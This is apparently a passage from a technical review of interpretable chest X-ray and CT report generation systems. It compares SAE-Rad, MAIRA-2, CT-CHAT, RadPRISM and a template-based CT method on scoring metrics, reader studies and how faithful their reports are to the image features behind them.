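RadFact gives every sentence the same weight. Suppose a radiologist writes four normal statements and reports a lung mass, while the generated report repeats the four normal statements but says the lungs are clear. Precision and recall are both 4/5, so a report that missed the mass gets an F1 of 0.80. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) adds a version for CT that scores only positive findings, which would give the generated report a recall of zero.

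Abdulaal and colleagues also used CheXbert to label the reports for the 14 CheXpert categories. Macro-F1 is the average of the categories' F1 scores, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one.

| System | RadFact F1 | Macro-F1, 14 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Report copied from the most similar training film | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 |

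SAE-Rad matches CheXagent on RadFact and scores 52% higher on macro-F1. It reaches 74% of MAIRA-2's RadFact score and 82% of its macro-F1. The paper's text gives the second percentage as 89.9%, which doesn't match its table.

Abdulaal and colleagues ran CheXagent themselves but copied MAIRA-2's scores from its paper. The test sets also differ, with 3,403 films for SAE-Rad and 2,461 studies for MAIRA-2. Scores from different papers can differ widely for reasons other than quality. The best macro-F1 over 14 categories in the *RadSight* (2026) comparison of chest X-ray models is 29.87, well below MAIRA-2's figure from two years earlier.

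#### How much comes from the past reports

In a smaller experiment on 60 films, Abdulaal and colleagues changed the background text that Claude received and kept the same dictionary of features.

| Background text | RadFact precision | RadFact recall | RadFact F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 28.2 | 32.7 |
| Indication | 38.5 | 32.4 | 35.2 |
| Indication and past reports | 37.3 | 39.8 | 38.5 |

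The background text raised F1 by nearly 6 points without any change to the features. SAE-Rad's lead over CheXagent is only 0.3 points, so it means little unless both systems had the same text. The experiment also lacks the most useful control, which would give Claude the indication and past reports but no features. That score would show how much of the report Claude could write without any information from the film.

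### A reader study with ten films

A radiologist at grade ST3, a trainee grade in the UK, also reviewed 30 reports, totalling 165 sentences, without knowing which system had produced each one. Each of ten films had one report from SAE-Rad, one from CheXagent and one taken from the most similar training film. The radiologist could keep, edit or delete each sentence, and rated the clinical importance of any error.

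| System | Sentences | Edited or deleted | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar training film | 44 | 35 (80%) | 5 |
| CheXagent | 62 | 52 (84%) | 8 |
| SAE-Rad | 59 | 45 (76%) | 3 |

Abdulaal and colleagues emphasize that SAE-Rad had the fewest significant errors, in 3 sentences compared with 8 for CheXagent. But even if every sentence were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Sentences from the same report aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than that.

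The study indicates that most of SAE-Rad's sentences needed editing. The radiologist kept 14 of 59, whereas the radiologist who reviewed MAIRA-2 accepted 123 of 135. The gap is large, although the two studies used different films and different readers, and most of the edits to SAE-Rad's reports had no clinical impact. The radiologist reviewing SAE-Rad didn't see past films, so couldn't check a statement that something was unchanged. Nobody compared the sentences with the features that were supposed to have produced them.

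### Editing a normal CT report

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues removed the language model from the writing step. They turned the ten-channel probes on Pillar-0 into yes-or-no detections of 18 findings, choosing each threshold to maximize F1 on the calibration scans. A fixed program then writes the report, starting with the most common findings text in the training reports, which describes a normal chest. It splits this text into sentences, matches them to findings by keyword, and removes some according to the detections. For each detected finding, it adds a stock sentence taken from the most common positive sentence about that finding.

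The researchers used 1,564 scans to test other ways of writing the report from the same detections. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all 18 findings before computing F1, so common findings count for more than in macro-F1. BLEU-1 measures how many of a report's words also appear in the radiologist's report.

| Writer | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited normal report | 0.549 | 0.492 | 0.483 |
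| Most similar normal report, edited | 0.544 | 0.486 | 0.414 |
| Most similar report, edited | 0.540 | 0.484 | 0.439 |
| Plain list of present and absent findings | 0.441 | 0.408 | 0.015 |
| General language model given the list | 0.315 | 0.317 | 0.057 |

The language model lost over 40% of the micro-F1 with the same detections, so the writing step can lower the score as much as a poor detector can. It isn't clear how much of the loss came from dropped or invented findings. The plain list contains every detection and still scores well below the edited report. That gap must come largely from the software that labels the reports, which was trained on ordinary radiology prose and probably mislabels lists. Labeling errors may also explain some of the language model's loss.

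#### The comparison with CT-CHAT and radiologists

In their main comparison, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report a micro-F1 of 0.549, against 0.184 for CT-CHAT, a model trained to answer questions and write reports about chest CT. They copied the CT-CHAT figure from its original paper, and it is probably a macro-F1, since two other papers measured similar macro-F1 scores for CT-CHAT's reports: 0.178 in *Decompose and Describe* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) and 0.189 in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026). If so, the macro-F1 comparison is 0.492 against 0.184, which is still a large difference. However, *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* lists a higher score for CT-CHAT, 0.287.

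The radiologists' own reports score 0.962, which is better read as a ceiling for the scoring method and doesn't measure how well radiologists read scans. *Enhancing Fine-Grained Spatial Grounding in 3D CT Report Generation via Discriminative Guidance* (2026) states that people labelled only 1,000 of the reports by hand. A text classifier, RadBERT, was trained on 800 of these and then labelled the reports that people hadn't. A RadBERT classifier also does the scoring, so the 0.962 mostly reflects how consistently software labels the same reports.

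BLEU-1 is even less informative. Unrelated reports score 0.385 against each other because they share so many stock phrases, and CT-CHAT's 0.373 is below that.

### RadPRISM: fixing the names before training

*RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) names its features before learning them, the reverse of SAE-Rad's order. Two radiologists defined 19 concepts, such as pleural effusion, pacemaker and fracture. A language model then split the reports from 203,602 chest X-ray examinations into separate passages for each concept.

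RadPRISM uses the frozen image encoder from MAIRA-2. A small trained layer turns the encoder's patches into 19 vectors per film, one for each concept, such as effusion. Training pulls each vector toward what the radiologist wrote about that concept on that film and away from what radiologists wrote about it on other films, using only films whose reports have text on the concept.

On held-out films from the same hospital, the average AUROC was 0.868. A version trained with the same encoders and data, but to match one vector to the whole report, reached 0.717. Most of the information was already in the encoder, since probes trained on its class token with labelled films reached 0.859.

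RadPRISM retrieves passages from training reports instead of writing a report. For each concept, it picks the passages that best match the film's vector. In a study of 200 films, radiology residents judged at least one of the top three passages correct 78% of the time. Only one resident assessed each film, so the study couldn't measure how often two readers would agree. The passages can include details that a yes-or-no label leaves out, such as the type of catheter or the side of an effusion.

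When RadPRISM's yes-or-no prediction for a concept agreed with its top retrieved passage, both were more often correct. A disagreement could therefore flag a concept for a human to check.

Fixing the names in advance removes the need to guess them, but it doesn't guarantee that a vector responds to the named finding. On a public test set, RadPRISM detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.973, yet the strongest point of its attention fell inside the radiologists' outline in only 10% of cases, compared with 98% for cardiomegaly. Drexel and colleagues suggest that the model recognizes pneumothorax from context, such as a chest tube, because the thin line at the edge of the lung is near the limit of the image resolution.

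The 19 vectors can also overlap. Each concept has its own training target, but training doesn't penalize the effusion vector for carrying information about atelectasis. The system has no vector for a finding that the radiologists left off the list, while an SAE can learn features that no one specified in advance.

### Are these reports faithful by construction?

Abdulaal and colleagues describe SAE-Rad as "verifiably faithful" to the image encoder. A report is faithful in this sense if its sentences reflect what the encoder computed from the image. Part of this is easy to check, because anyone can list the active features and their descriptions. But there are two steps between a feature and a sentence, and either can introduce errors.

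First, a feature's name can introduce an error. For the feature that might track the heart, the aorta or both, Claude wrote a description that combines the two, although only five of the ten reports mention both. Whenever this feature is active, the writing step receives a statement that the patient has both findings. A report that repeats this statement matches the description but may still be wrong about the film.

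The other is the writing. SAE-Rad's published reports contain statements that one film can't support:

| Statement in a report | Where it may have come from |
|---|---|
| The heart outline is unchanged from earlier studies | A past report, or a phrase carried into a feature's description |
| The patient has a history of melanoma | The indication or a past report |
| The enlarged heart is not currently linked to significant heart failure | Claude's deduction |
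| Small nodules may be present but a CT would show them better | A description that Claude doubted, or a past report |

Some of these statements may be true and useful, and a radiologist would also consult past reports. But a reader can't trace these statements to a feature, and the reports don't mark which sentences are based on one.

Several tests would measure the problem. Researchers could delete one feature from the list and check whether its sentence disappears. They could give Claude the features from another patient's film, keep the past reports the same, and see how much of the report changes. They could also have Claude cite a feature for every sentence, then use RadFact's method to judge whether the cited description supports the sentence. Abdulaal and colleagues report none of these tests. They note that a simple program could join the descriptions without a language model, which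 would make every sentence traceable, but they give no scores for reports made this way.

The CT system comes closer to the ideal. Its program never adds a finding that the probes didn't detect, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe as having no hallucinated positives. This is true only relative to the detections, since a false detection still produces a false sentence. A stock sentence can also include details that the probes didn't detect. If the most common sentence about nodules places them in both lungs, the report will say so for every patient with a detected nodule.

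Tracing a sentence back to its channels may not explain much. Some findings, such as the two kinds of arterial calcification, share nearly all their channels, so two different sentences can rest on almost the same evidence.

### What report scores prove about the features

A report score tests the encoder, features, names and writer as a whole, so a good score is evidence that they work reasonably well together. SAE-Rad's macro-F1 of 34.3 would be hard to reach if most of the names were unrelated to the films. But the score can't show that any particular name is right, and if a report misses an effusion, any of the four parts could be at fault.

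A good score also doesn't show that sparse or interpretable features are the reason for it. Identifying the findings before writing helps even when no one has looked for features. When Wang and colleagues trained CT-CHAT to list the positive findings before writing, its macro-F1 was 0.307, compared with 0.177 after training on reports alone. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues used an ordinary trained classifier to detect findings and a frozen language model to write. Their system's macro-F1 was 0.486, almost the same as the ten-channel system's 0.492. In *EXACT* (2026), CT-CHAT's F1 rose from 0.165 to 0.427 after a refinement step that used the detected diseases.

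Wang and colleagues offer a reason this helps. All five models they tested on chest CT were better at answering yes-or-no questions about findings than at mentioning the same findings in a report. The gap was largest for HuluMed-7B, which found 87.2% of the positive findings when asked about each one but included only 15.4% in its reports. It also answered "yes" too readily, with a precision of 33.4%, which accounts for part of that gap.

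The ten-channel system's score depends on its detections. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues kept the template but fitted the probes on another institution's scans, F1 fell from 0.549 to 0.448. They could test whether the choice of channels matters by filling the same template with detections from all 1,152 channels or from the supervised classifier. The equivalent control for SAE-Rad is to shuffle the descriptions among the features and regenerate the reports. If the score barely changed, Claude would be getting most of the reports' content from somewhere other than the named features.
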